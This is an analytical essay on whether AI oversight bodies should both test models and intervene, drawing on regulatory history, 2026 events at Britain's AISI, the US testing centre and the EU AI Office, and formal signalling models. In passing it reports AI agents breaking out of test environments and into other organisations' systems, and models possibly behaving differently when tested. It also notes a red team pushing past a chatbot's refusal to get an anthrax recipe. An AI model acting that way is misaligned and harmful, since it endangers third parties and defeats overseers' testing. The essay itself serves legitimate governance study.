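# Should the body that monitors AI also have the power to intervene?

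## Monitoring, intervention and the ways to arrange them

Overseeing artificial intelligence means finding out what an AI system can do and how its developer handles it, and deciding whether the developer must change course. A government can give both jobs to one organisation or split them between two, and governments have tried each. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models but "is not a regulator", according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), while the European Union's AI Office has powers to do both jobs. Other fields faced the same choice long before AI. Bank examiners, nuclear inspectors and arms inspectors work under different arrangements, and the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) both collects intelligence and runs secret operations abroad. Arguments over which arrangement works better centre on speed of response, conflicts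 of interest and the body's credibility.

### Two kinds of power

Monitoring powers let a body obtain information and report it, for example by accessing and testing a model, carrying out inspections, compelling disclosure of records, collecting incident reports or publishing findings. Intervention powers let a body change what the monitored party does, for example by pausing a training run, prohibiting a release, recalling a product, ordering changes or imposing a fine.

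Monitoring includes reaching a verdict. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries, divides an AI audit into developing the test, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. A tester can do all three and conclude that a model is dangerous without changing the model. Intervention begins when someone decides what to do about that conclusion, which is why the paper separately recommends that regulators connect audit results to enforcement.

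Compelled access, a legal right to information or models, is harder to classify, but it belongs with monitoring. It is plainly coercive, since a company must hand over an unreleased model it would rather keep to itself. The company may still go on training and selling as it had planned. American law draws a similar line. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo, 2019), a study of nineteen large US federal regulators, defines monitoring authority as the power to collect nonpublic information from firms regularly and without suspicion of wrongdoing, through visits or required reports. It quotes the Supreme Court's description of "visitation", the right to oversee a corporation's affairs, as "quite separate from the power to enforce the law". The Court had already given weight to a similar distinction in 1960, when it upheld a commission's rules of procedure against a constitutional challenge in *Hannah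 v. Larche* because the commission only investigated and found facts, and did not adjudicate.

Monitoring and intervention partly overlap. A right of access is worth little if firms can refuse without consequence, so somebody must be able to penalise refusal, and a monitor that can impose fines itself has a small power to intervene. A law can avoid this by making the monitor go to court. Inspectors can also punish a firm simply by inspecting it more often and more intensely, as Van Loo points out, and he counts public shaming among their sanctions.

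Where a product needs approval before sale, a regulator can keep it off the market without banning it, by asking for more information. At the start of the 1960s, Frances Kelsey, about a month into her job as an examiner at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application for a new sleeping drug that her supervisors described as routine. According to Van Loo, she withheld approval by repeatedly asking for stronger clinical evidence, while the manufacturer pressed her to hurry. The drug was thalidomide, which caused an estimated 10,000 deaths or limb malformations among babies in Germany alone. An AI licensing scheme would let its testers hold up a release in the same way, whatever their formal powers.

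### One finding under four arrangements

Suppose an AI company has finished training a model and plans to release it in twelve days. A tester from an oversight body puts the model inside a simulation of an electricity company's network and tells it to reach the controls. It succeeds in nine of twenty runs without human help. The AI company accepts the count but disputes what it means, because the simulated network lacked defences that real operators have.

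If the tester works for a combined body, which can both monitor and intervene, she tells her manager, the manager tells the director, and the director can order the company to hold the release that afternoon. The company may learn of the finding and the order from the same letter. It can take its objections to the director, who has already sided with the tester, and then to a court if the law allows. Outsiders hear of the finding, if at all, as the reason for an order. Van Loo notes that American inspectors can already order oil drilling or food manufacturing to shut down immediately.

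Internal separation keeps monitoring and intervention in one organisation but gives their staff different chains of command. The testing branch sends a report of the nine successes to enforcement staff who took no part in the test, and they decide whether to order a delay. The company can now dispute the test with one branch and the remedy with the other. A tester who thinks the enforcement branch is failing to act on her finding can complain, but only to the chief executive, who oversees both branches and can put pressure on either. Much depends on whether testers must pass on everything they learn or only findings above an agreed level of danger, a rule that no organisation chart shows.

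If the bodies are separate, a testing institute sends its report to a regulator, and ideally to the company, and the regulator decides what to do. The regulator did not see the test and may want to run it again. It also hears the company's point about missing defences for the first time, which gives the company a real second hearing before people who have no pride invested in the result. All this takes time, and only twelve days are available. If the regulator does nothing, the institute can publish or go to the legislature, provided that the law and its access agreement with the company permit it. If they do not, the people most worried about the model can do nothing about its release.

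The last arrangement keeps the two bodies separate but lets the institute halt the release briefly, say for ten days, until the regulator confirms or lifts the halt. This gives both organisations a decision to make. The company takes its objection to the regulator and knows the date by which it will have an answer.

A law that lets the institute order a halt must settle what happens if the regulator is slow to act, since a halt that lapses favours the company and one that continues becomes a ban that nobody chose. It must also settle whether the institute may renew the halt. Wisconsin's medical licensing statute answered these questions, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) records. The state's examining board could suspend a doctor without formal proceedings for up to three months at a time, and at most twice in a row. It had to start a separate action to take the licence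 away permanently. The board also investigated the doctors, so the parallel extends only to the time limit and the handover to a separate action.

### Findings, enforcement and candour

People who say an oversight body needs credibility may mean any of three things. Credibility of findings is whether the public, decision-makers and the monitored party believe what the monitor reports, for example whether a minister accepts that nine runs out of twenty means danger. Credibility of enforcement is whether the monitored party expects a bad finding to have consequences. Candour is how willing the monitored party and its staff are to disclose problems to the monitor. It affects whether an engineer who saw the model do something similar a month ago tells the tester.

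An arrangement can raise one of these and lower another. Under the combined body, the company has good reason to expect consequences, so credibility of enforcement is high. But the engineer may say nothing, because anything she tells the tester also reaches the organisation that can stop her company's release. Trust in the findings could also suffer. Outsiders may suspect that the body wanted to block the model and built a soft target to justify it, or that a clean result came from a director who wanted to avoid the fight a bad one would have forced him to start.

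Moving the tester into a separate institute eases both suspicions and may make the engineer more willing to speak openly. But if the regulator doesn't act on the institute's first few reports, companies will learn that they can receive its testers politely and change nothing, even when engineers are candid and the findings are believable.

Firms care whether enforcement staff attend examinations. Van Loo reports that when the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which combines monitoring and intervention, began sending enforcement lawyers to routine bank examinations, bankers opposed the practice relentlessly and the bureau eventually ended it. Their opposition does not establish that they had been disclosing less, because they had an obvious interest in seeing fewer enforcement lawyers whatever they were telling the examiners.

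Splitting the organisations is also not enough to make people speak candidly. If the institute forwards every remark to the regulator, the engineer has the same reason to keep quiet as before. A temporary stop power restores some of that reason even if the institute forwards nothing, because the tester can now delay the company by ten days. However, a company that expects heavy punishment for concealment may disclose more to a body that can impose it.

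The argument for combining the powers starts from the twelve days. The people who understand a finding best should be able to act on it, because every handover loses time and detail, and a company has little reason to heed a monitor whose reports have no consequences. The argument for separating them is that people tell less to someone who can punish them, and that a body which must act on its findings has a motive to distort them, overstating the danger if it wants to act and understating it if it does not. The disagreement depends partly on how a monitor learns what it needs to know. It can accept some loss of candour if compelled access and its own tests are enough, but not if the important facts are ones that only insiders know to mention.

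### Two conflicts that are easily confused with this one

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the obvious precedent for breaking up an oversight body, but its breakup separated promotion from regulation, rather than monitoring from intervention. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the AEC the jobs of encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to *Our History* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor as regulator. During the 1960s a growing number of critics charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too lax. By 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* cited "growing criticism that there is a basic conflict" between the two jobs.

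The AEC's budget gave the critics some support. In fiscal year 1969, regulation received $9 million, or 3.8 per cent, of the $239 million for civilian reactor development and regulation. By 1974 its share was still only 14 per cent. Regulation had its own division and director, but the commissioners above them were also responsible for developing the technology.

According to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), President Gerald Ford signed the act that split the AEC on 11 October 1974, and its two successors began work the following January. One took over research and development, and the other, the NRC, took over regulation, with powers both to monitor and to intervene. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted the new regulator to license and inspect plants and to receive prompt reports of defects from the industry. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* sets out its power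 to make safety standards by rule or order and to enforce them. Congress thus dealt with the conflict between promoting an industry and policing it by creating a separate regulator that combined monitoring and intervention. The AEC's fate is a good reason not to let an AI regulator double as an AI investment agency, but it is very little help in deciding whether the regulator should do its own testing.

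Biber (2011), in *The Problem of Environmental Monitoring*, argues for separate monitoring agencies because, he says, an agency with a mission will avoid collecting data that interferes with it. His example is an agency focused on timber production, which might prefer not to know too much about the wildlife in its forests, since the knowledge could create pressure to log less. His argument needs some adapting for AI, because it concerns monitoring the state of air, water and wildlife and expressly excludes monitoring firms' compliance. A regulator with no mandate to promote AI lacks the timber agency's motive, but it could acquire a milder one after approving a model, since unfavorable data would force it to explain why it was wrong.

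The other conflict is between prosecuting and judging. *Withrow v. Larkin* concerned Duane Larkin, a doctor who performed abortions in Milwaukee. In 1973 Wisconsin's examining board investigated him for practising under another name and splitting fees, among other things, and then announced a hearing where it would decide whether to suspend his licence. A federal district court stopped the hearing because it thought a board could not fairly rule on charges that grew out of its own investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It held that combining the two functions does not by itself violate due process, and that anyone who claims otherwise must overcome a presumption that officials are honest. The justices compared the board to a judge who issues an arrest warrant and later presides at the trial. They also called the concern about investigators who judge "substantial", and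 left room for cases in which the particular facts make the risk of unfairness intolerable.

That worry has a long history in American law. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1950 that one fundamental purpose of the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute governing how federal agencies operate, was to curb the practice of making one person both prosecutor and judge. The act bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide it, but exempts the members who head the agency. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* describes *Withrow* as the accepted view for decades, but says a 2016 ruling on the disqualification of judges raises a substantial question about one part of it.

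All of this is about fairness to the accused once there is an accusation. The choice between combined and separate bodies matters earlier, when a company is deciding what to tell the tester, and it matters to people who are not parties to any case, such as a minister deciding whether to believe the result. A change that addresses one of these concerns can leave the other untouched. Taking the testers out of a regulator leaves the regulator just as free to prosecute and judge. Conversely, after Wisconsin's board lost in the district court, it began assigning each new case to a single member for investigation and keeping the others away from the evidence until the hearing. This internal separation probably made the hearings fairer, but a doctor deciding how much to admit to the investigating member would still have been talking to the board that could suspend him.

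## What AI oversight bodies can do, and what happened in 2026

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a government body that examines advanced AI models, but only the European one can order a company to change anything. The British and American bodies need a company's consent even to see its model. During 2026, AI systems broke out of their test environments and attacked other organisations, the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from British testers, and the EU began using enforcement powers it had just acquired. These events are too few and recent to settle much, but they provide some early evidence on whether companies are more open with a body that cannot punish them.

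### Britain's AI Security Institute

AISI sees models before release because developers have agreed to show them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change this. AISI also cannot delay a release or impose a fine.

The institute can attack a model and tell the developer how the attack succeeded. A New York Times profile carried by The Indian Express describes four experts at the institute asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a recipe. The institute's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team's leader, Xander Davies, said that companies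 try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back.

If Davies is right, a monitor can change what companies do without the power to compel them, though it is hard to know how often this happens. AISI shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders cannot count the findings that companies ignored. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but some may remain unfixed.

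AISI also works with less information than a regulator might demand. Companies tell its researchers nothing about how they train their top models, so the researchers must judge a model mostly by its behaviour. This makes it harder to study one of the institute's research topics, whether models recognise a test and behave differently during it. A tester who suspects this would want to know what the model's training rewarded, but AISI can't require companies to disclose it.

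Ministers listen to the institute, even though it has no power to act on its own judgements. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AISI believed AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control it, though it was not certain, WSOC-TV reported. The warning suited Burnham, who wanted to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20, but he still chose to base his case on the institute's judgement.

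### The American testing centre

The American counterpart began the year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that tested models by agreement with their developers and published assessments. In May it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. CAISI could not require developers to give it access, but they often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do and not only what it will do for an ordinary customer.

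The centre's public assessments ended in June, after officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told it to stop publishing while the government implemented a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. OpenAI and other companies spoke up for it, so at least one monitored company apparently preferred it to the security agencies that might replace it.

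Order 14409 created a classified assessment of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days' access before the developer gives the model to selected partners. Participation is voluntary, but a company that has agreed to take part may find it hard to release a model while security officials are still asking questions about it. Frances Kelsey was able to delay thalidomide in a similar way, by asking for more evidence.

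In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models have passed it. Liu argues that this scheme is less credible because no outsider has both the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. This would separate monitoring from deciding, though Liu accepts that it would take more time and money. Outsiders cannot judge the present scheme because the White House finalised its testing framework in August without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

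By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name matches a late-September executive order that directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order did not change the legal definition, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

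It is harder to establish whether the centre has a new role. On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. These reports describe a change in whom the staff answer to, which gives them no new power over companies.

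Even so, the change could affect how much their findings count. Some people quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's, and has lacked a permanent head since its last one resigned after a few months. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but publication has halted, so the public would struggle to notice if it did, having no findings to compare with what the administration says.

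### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The EU gave one body the power both to monitor AI and to intervene. Article 88 of the AI Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many kinds of product. The Commission must entrust this work to its AI Office. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

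Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* sets out the Commission's powers, which escalate in steps. Under Article 91 the Commission can require documents and other information from a company. If that is not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A Commission spokesman said in September that it can also order a withdrawal or recall, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for obstructing an evaluation or breaking the substantive rules.

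The AI Office is part of the Commission, a political executive with many other interests. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compared this design with a separate agency, which would have left the Commission with less control over daily decisions, and favoured a mixture of the two. The difference matters more now that the companies under scrutiny are American and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US firms. If the AI Office finds a serious fault, the Commission has to decide what to do about it while also managing relations with the US government. Sceptics can cite those relations as a reason to doubt the office when it finds no fault.

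A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model. The law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if the computing power used to train it reaches a set threshold. The panel can use an alert to confirm that a model below the threshold has capabilities that put it in the same class. The Commission then decides whether to classify the model as systemically risky, which it can also do without an alert. Classification brings heavier duties, including adversarial testing, risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The company can contest the decision, and Novelli and colleagues expect some disputes to reach the EU's Court of Justice.

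The panel cannot classify the model or order the company to do anything. Its usefulness depends on the Commission taking an alert seriously, but unlike the Commission, the experts have no earlier decision about a model to defend. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The AI Office had the right to evaluate models before it had everything it needed to do so. According to etailment, in September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models. It had added 38 staff and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The channel lets engineers who distrust their employer report to the body that can act, but they have to trust that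 their reports will stay confidential.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), these embedded evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees and would see models before release. That could be better access than AISI has ever had. AISI's staff mostly work with the finished model, while an embedded evaluator might read internal discussions of a worrying result or ask the engineer who ran the training about it.

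But the companies control this access, and they can limit it or dispense with the evaluators, as the Associated Press notes. An embedded evaluator who concludes that a model is dangerous can tell the company, but whether she can tell anyone else is already in dispute. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings threaten the evaluators' independence, and raise doubts about how much time and information evaluators will get. Before the September promises, companies limited what outside testers could see and gave them very little time.

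A company has some good reasons to want a say over what evaluators publish. A report that explains how to defeat a model's safeguards is dangerous until the company has fixed them, and evaluators with an employee's access will come across trade secrets unrelated to safety. But a company with a general veto could also block findings that are merely embarrassing. Readers would then learn little from a favourable report, because they could not know whether an unfavourable one had been withheld. Allowing the company only to delay publication for a fixed time and remove listed kinds of technical detail would meet most of its legitimate concerns, but it would not help an evaluator who expects to lose her position after the first harsh report.

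Embedded evaluators thus have the weakest formal position of any monitor discussed here, though they may see the most. The EU can strengthen that position somewhat. Its law obliges developers of very capable models to use external testers, and in August the Commission asked companies what access those testers get and what happens to their recommendations, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that restricts its evaluators may now have to explain the restrictions to the Commission, which can fine it for a misleading answer.

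### Does a monitor without intervention powers get better access?

People who oppose giving monitors the power to intervene expect companies to share more with a body that cannot stop them. Events in April 2026 seemed to support this view. Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but did not release it to the public, fearing that the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings within six days of the announcement. The EU AI Office, which would gain the power to fine Anthropic four months later, did not receive the model.

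AISI had other advantages, though. It had been testing advanced models for more than two years and had recruited from Britain's intelligence agencies, which made it an obvious choice for testing a model whose main danger was hacking. Anthropic may simply have chosen the testers it thought most useful.

That access stopped when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic released the model only to approved partners and did not give it to AISI beforehand, although it did give it to similar American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. British officials told the Financial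 Times they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Politico's unnamed sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. ITPro asked both companies to confirm the story but had received no answer by publication. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month, so if the official was right, either the policy had exceptions or the American review was sometimes quick.

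The British government announced on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The Indian Express reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, named only one of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google was not one of the two companies in the Politico story, so his example did not show that either company had handed over what it had reportedly withheld. Narayan was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the gap between Politico's report and the first British press report of renewed access, on 11 October. That figure leaves out Mythos 5.1, which AISI had already missed by 1 September.

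This sequence shows that a monitor with no power to intervene can still lose its access overnight, and that AISI had no legal means of getting it back. It is much weaker evidence about what companies prefer. If the reports are right, the US government asked the companies to hold their models back, and a company could comply with that request even if it were comfortable with British testers. Nothing in the reports suggests that the companies feared what AISI would find.

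In September, American testers received a model that British testers did not. The American centre has no more power to stop a release than AISI does, so intervention powers cannot explain the difference, which followed nationality. This makes April's contrast between AISI and the EU AI Office poor evidence that companies avoid bodies with the power to fine, since Britain and the EU also differed in their relations with Washington. A better test would compare two bodies in one country, one with intervention powers and one without, that asked the same company for the same model.

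The power to block a release would have achieved little with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not offering the model to anyone in Britain. For a model on general sale, a rule that AISI must test it first would have put real pressure on the company, but would also have caught it between two governments. AISI plainly lacked the power to compel access. Parliament could grant that power, and have a court or another regulator punish refusal, without giving AISI the power to stop a release. September's events therefore support a stronger monitoring power, but provide little evidence on whether the monitor should also intervene.

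They also show how far the American arrangement had moved from a simple testing centre. Cairncross heads the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited him in the spring to help manage the centre. If the reports are right, the same officials influenced both what the American testers did and which other testers companies would admit. In effect this was an informal combined body, with no published rules on when it could ask a company to hold something back.

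### What the EU's information requests have produced

The EU's record should show whether companies become less open with a body that can punish them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. At the end of July, days before the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents privately before making them public. The companies disclosed the incidents knowing that the powers were coming, although they may have wanted to start on good terms with their future regulator.

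The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. (Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv reported the requests on the 26th.) One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not responded to informal approaches about copyright. The copyright requests are a small point in favour of compulsion, since the Commission turned to it after informal approaches had failed.

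Commentators disagree about how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls them legally binding and says that a company could be fined for ignoring one. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under a separate part of the law, which covers AI systems and not general-purpose models, a company does not have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Euractiv, a company that ignored the first letter would receive another, and would risk a fine only if it ignored that too.

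Nobody has tested this, because the companies replied. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists in November that all the leading companies had answered the questions about safety and that the AI Office was studying their answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. In September, AISI could only talk to the companies and wait, but it wanted the models themselves, whereas the EU had asked for accounts of what companies do. Written answers are easier for a company to give, but they don't let the AI Office check independently whether the company's safeguards work.

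On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Press reports disagree on whether this was the first time it had asked. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites an October Euronews report that the office was already asking about the incidents because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

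Virkkunen said that the companies had been reporting incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her explanation was that companies sometimes do not know what their agents have been doing, although someone who thinks that fines make companies secretive could take the missing reports as confirmation. If Virkkunen is right, neither goodwill nor the threat of a fine would have produced those reports. The AI Office would need companies to keep better records of their agents' activity, and it would probably need the right to search those records itself.

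Later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the answers. So in its first months the combined body had used its monitoring powers but none of its powers to make a company change course. It may have been building a case properly, or it may have been reluctant to act, and the record is too short to tell which.

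The AI Office may also lack the authority. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened during the companies' own testing and the act has exemptions for research. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during internal research. If the act does not cover the incidents, the AI Office can still take a model off the European market but cannot use the act to punish what happened in these tests.

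## What formal models predict

A formal model can isolate the effect of giving AISI the power to block releases because everything else in the model can be held fixed, whereas nobody can rerun 2026 with only that change. Economists have modelled similar choices for companies, tax offices and hazardous industries since the 1980s, and they reached different answers because they worried about different problems. Each answer follows from its assumptions, so it is useful to find the assumption that matters most and check whether it holds for AI oversight.

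### Reporting to someone with different aims

Suppose that a testing institute knows how dangerous an AI system is, and that a regulator which doesn't know must decide how strictly to treat it. Whatever the danger, the institute wants somewhat stricter treatment than the regulator does. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied how much an informed party can communicate when it can say anything without penalty and the other side cannot check it. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the informed party divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band contains the truth. They found that reports become more informative as the two sides' aims get closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem.

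In the standard example, danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants strictness equal to the danger, and the institute wants that level plus a constant bias, b. The loss from a decision is the square of the gap between its strictness and the danger, which assumes that the regulator's aims are the right ones.

Suppose the bias is 0.1. If the regulator believed every report, the institute would report 0.6 when the danger was 0.5. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, the institute would respond by adding 0.2, and exact figures would soon become uninformative. A cruder report can still be informative. The institute says "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above, and the regulator sets strictness at the midpoint of the reported band, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the institute wants a strictness of 0.4, which is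 equally far from both responses. It prefers the response to "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and the response to "high" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. The average loss is 0.031.

If the same institute made the decision itself, it would overshoot by 0.1 every time, for a loss of 0.1², or 0.010. If the regulator decided instead, it would avoid that error but would have to rely on a very rough picture of the danger, and in this case the loss would be three times as large.

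The loss from a combined body is b². The loss from separate bodies is 1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3, where N, the number of bands, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

| Bias (b) | Bands in the report (N) | Loss with separate bodies | Loss with a combined body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
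| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

At a bias of 0.3 only one band remains. The institute would rather say "high" whatever it found, so the regulator learns nothing from its report and picks 0.5 every time. The regulator still does slightly better than the institute would. In this example separation gives the better result only when the report carries no information, because with two or more bands the second term of the formula alone is at least b², the loss if the institute decided.

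Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concluded that managers and officials who must rely on a better-informed agent do better to delegate the decision than to ask for a report, as long as the conflict between them and the agent is not too large compared with their uncertainty. For AI, this favours giving one body both powers when the testers' aims are roughly right and outsiders know little, even before counting the time it takes to pass findings to a separate body.

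Both papers take the bias as fixed, whoever decides. Many people who want to separate the powers believe the opposite. They expect a body that approved an AI system last year to defend the approval this year, so that holding the power to intervene makes it more biased than a body that only tests. Suppose, going beyond both papers, that intervention powers raise the bias from 0.1 to 0.3. The right comparison is then between separate bodies with a bias of 0.1 and a combined body with a bias of 0.3, and separation wins easily, with a loss of 0.031 against 0.090. In fact the bias would only need to rise from 0.1 to about 0.18 for separation to come out ahead. (A body defending an approval would lean towards leniency, but the arithmetic is the same in either direction.)

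These figures are invented, and a different pair could reverse the result, but they do narrow the dispute. Showing that an AI regulator is biased is not enough to justify taking the decision away from its testers, because a separate institute may be biased too. The case for separation depends on how much bias the power to intervene adds.

So far in this example, the institute has known the exact danger whether or not it could act on it. If companies tell a combined body less, it will have incomplete information as well as a bias. At a bias of 0.1, separation becomes the better choice if more than a quarter of the original uncertainty, measured as variance, remains unresolved for the combined body, provided that companies still tell a separate institute everything.

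The result also changes if the regulator's aims differ from the public's. If the institute wants exactly what the public wants, but the regulator leans towards leniency by 0.1 because it fears a quarrel with a foreign government, the public loses 0.041 with separate bodies and nothing with a combined body. Someone who distrusts the politics of the European Commission therefore has a reason to want its testers to decide more, even though the usual worry about the AI Office is that it holds too many powers.

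The result would reverse more completely if the regulator could check the institute's evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with games of "verifiable disclosure", in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. If the institute wants strict treatment, it will always show evidence of great danger, so a regulator that sees no evidence assumes that the danger is small. An institute with evidence of moderate danger must therefore show it too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of danger, so the regulator learns everything the institute knows. Separate bodies then have no loss and outperform a combined body at every level of bias.

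The argument works only if the regulator knows that the institute has evidence to show. AI testing probably produces some evidence that the regulator can easily confirm and some that it can't. A regulator can confirm from the logs that an AI system reached the controls of a simulated power network in nine runs out of twenty. It is harder to confirm a tester's judgement that real defences would not have stopped the system. Requiring the institute to hand over its logs and test environments along with its conclusions would therefore remove some of the disadvantage of separating the two bodies.

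Dessein also looked at arrangements between the two extremes and found that it is sometimes best to give the decision to an intermediary. Keeping a veto, however, typically leaves the person at the top worse off, unless the conflict of aims is extreme. A regulator that can lift an institute's halt holds something close to a veto, so this result counts against a temporary stop power. But the example doesn't include a company that deserves a hearing, which weakens the objection.

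Alonso (2009), in *Strategic control and strategic communication*, is more encouraging about shared control. In his model, the informed party controls one of two related activities. Sharing control this way improves communication when the activities are complementary, meaning that each is more valuable alongside the other, and sometimes the improvement is enough to make up for the loss of control. It makes communication worse when one activity can replace the other. A brief halt and a well-chosen order to fix the fault are plausibly complementary, since the halt gives time for the repair. But if the institute can renew its halts until nobody needs an order, the halts replace the order and the institute has more reason to distort its reports, which is another argument for a strict time limit.

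### Bribing the monitor

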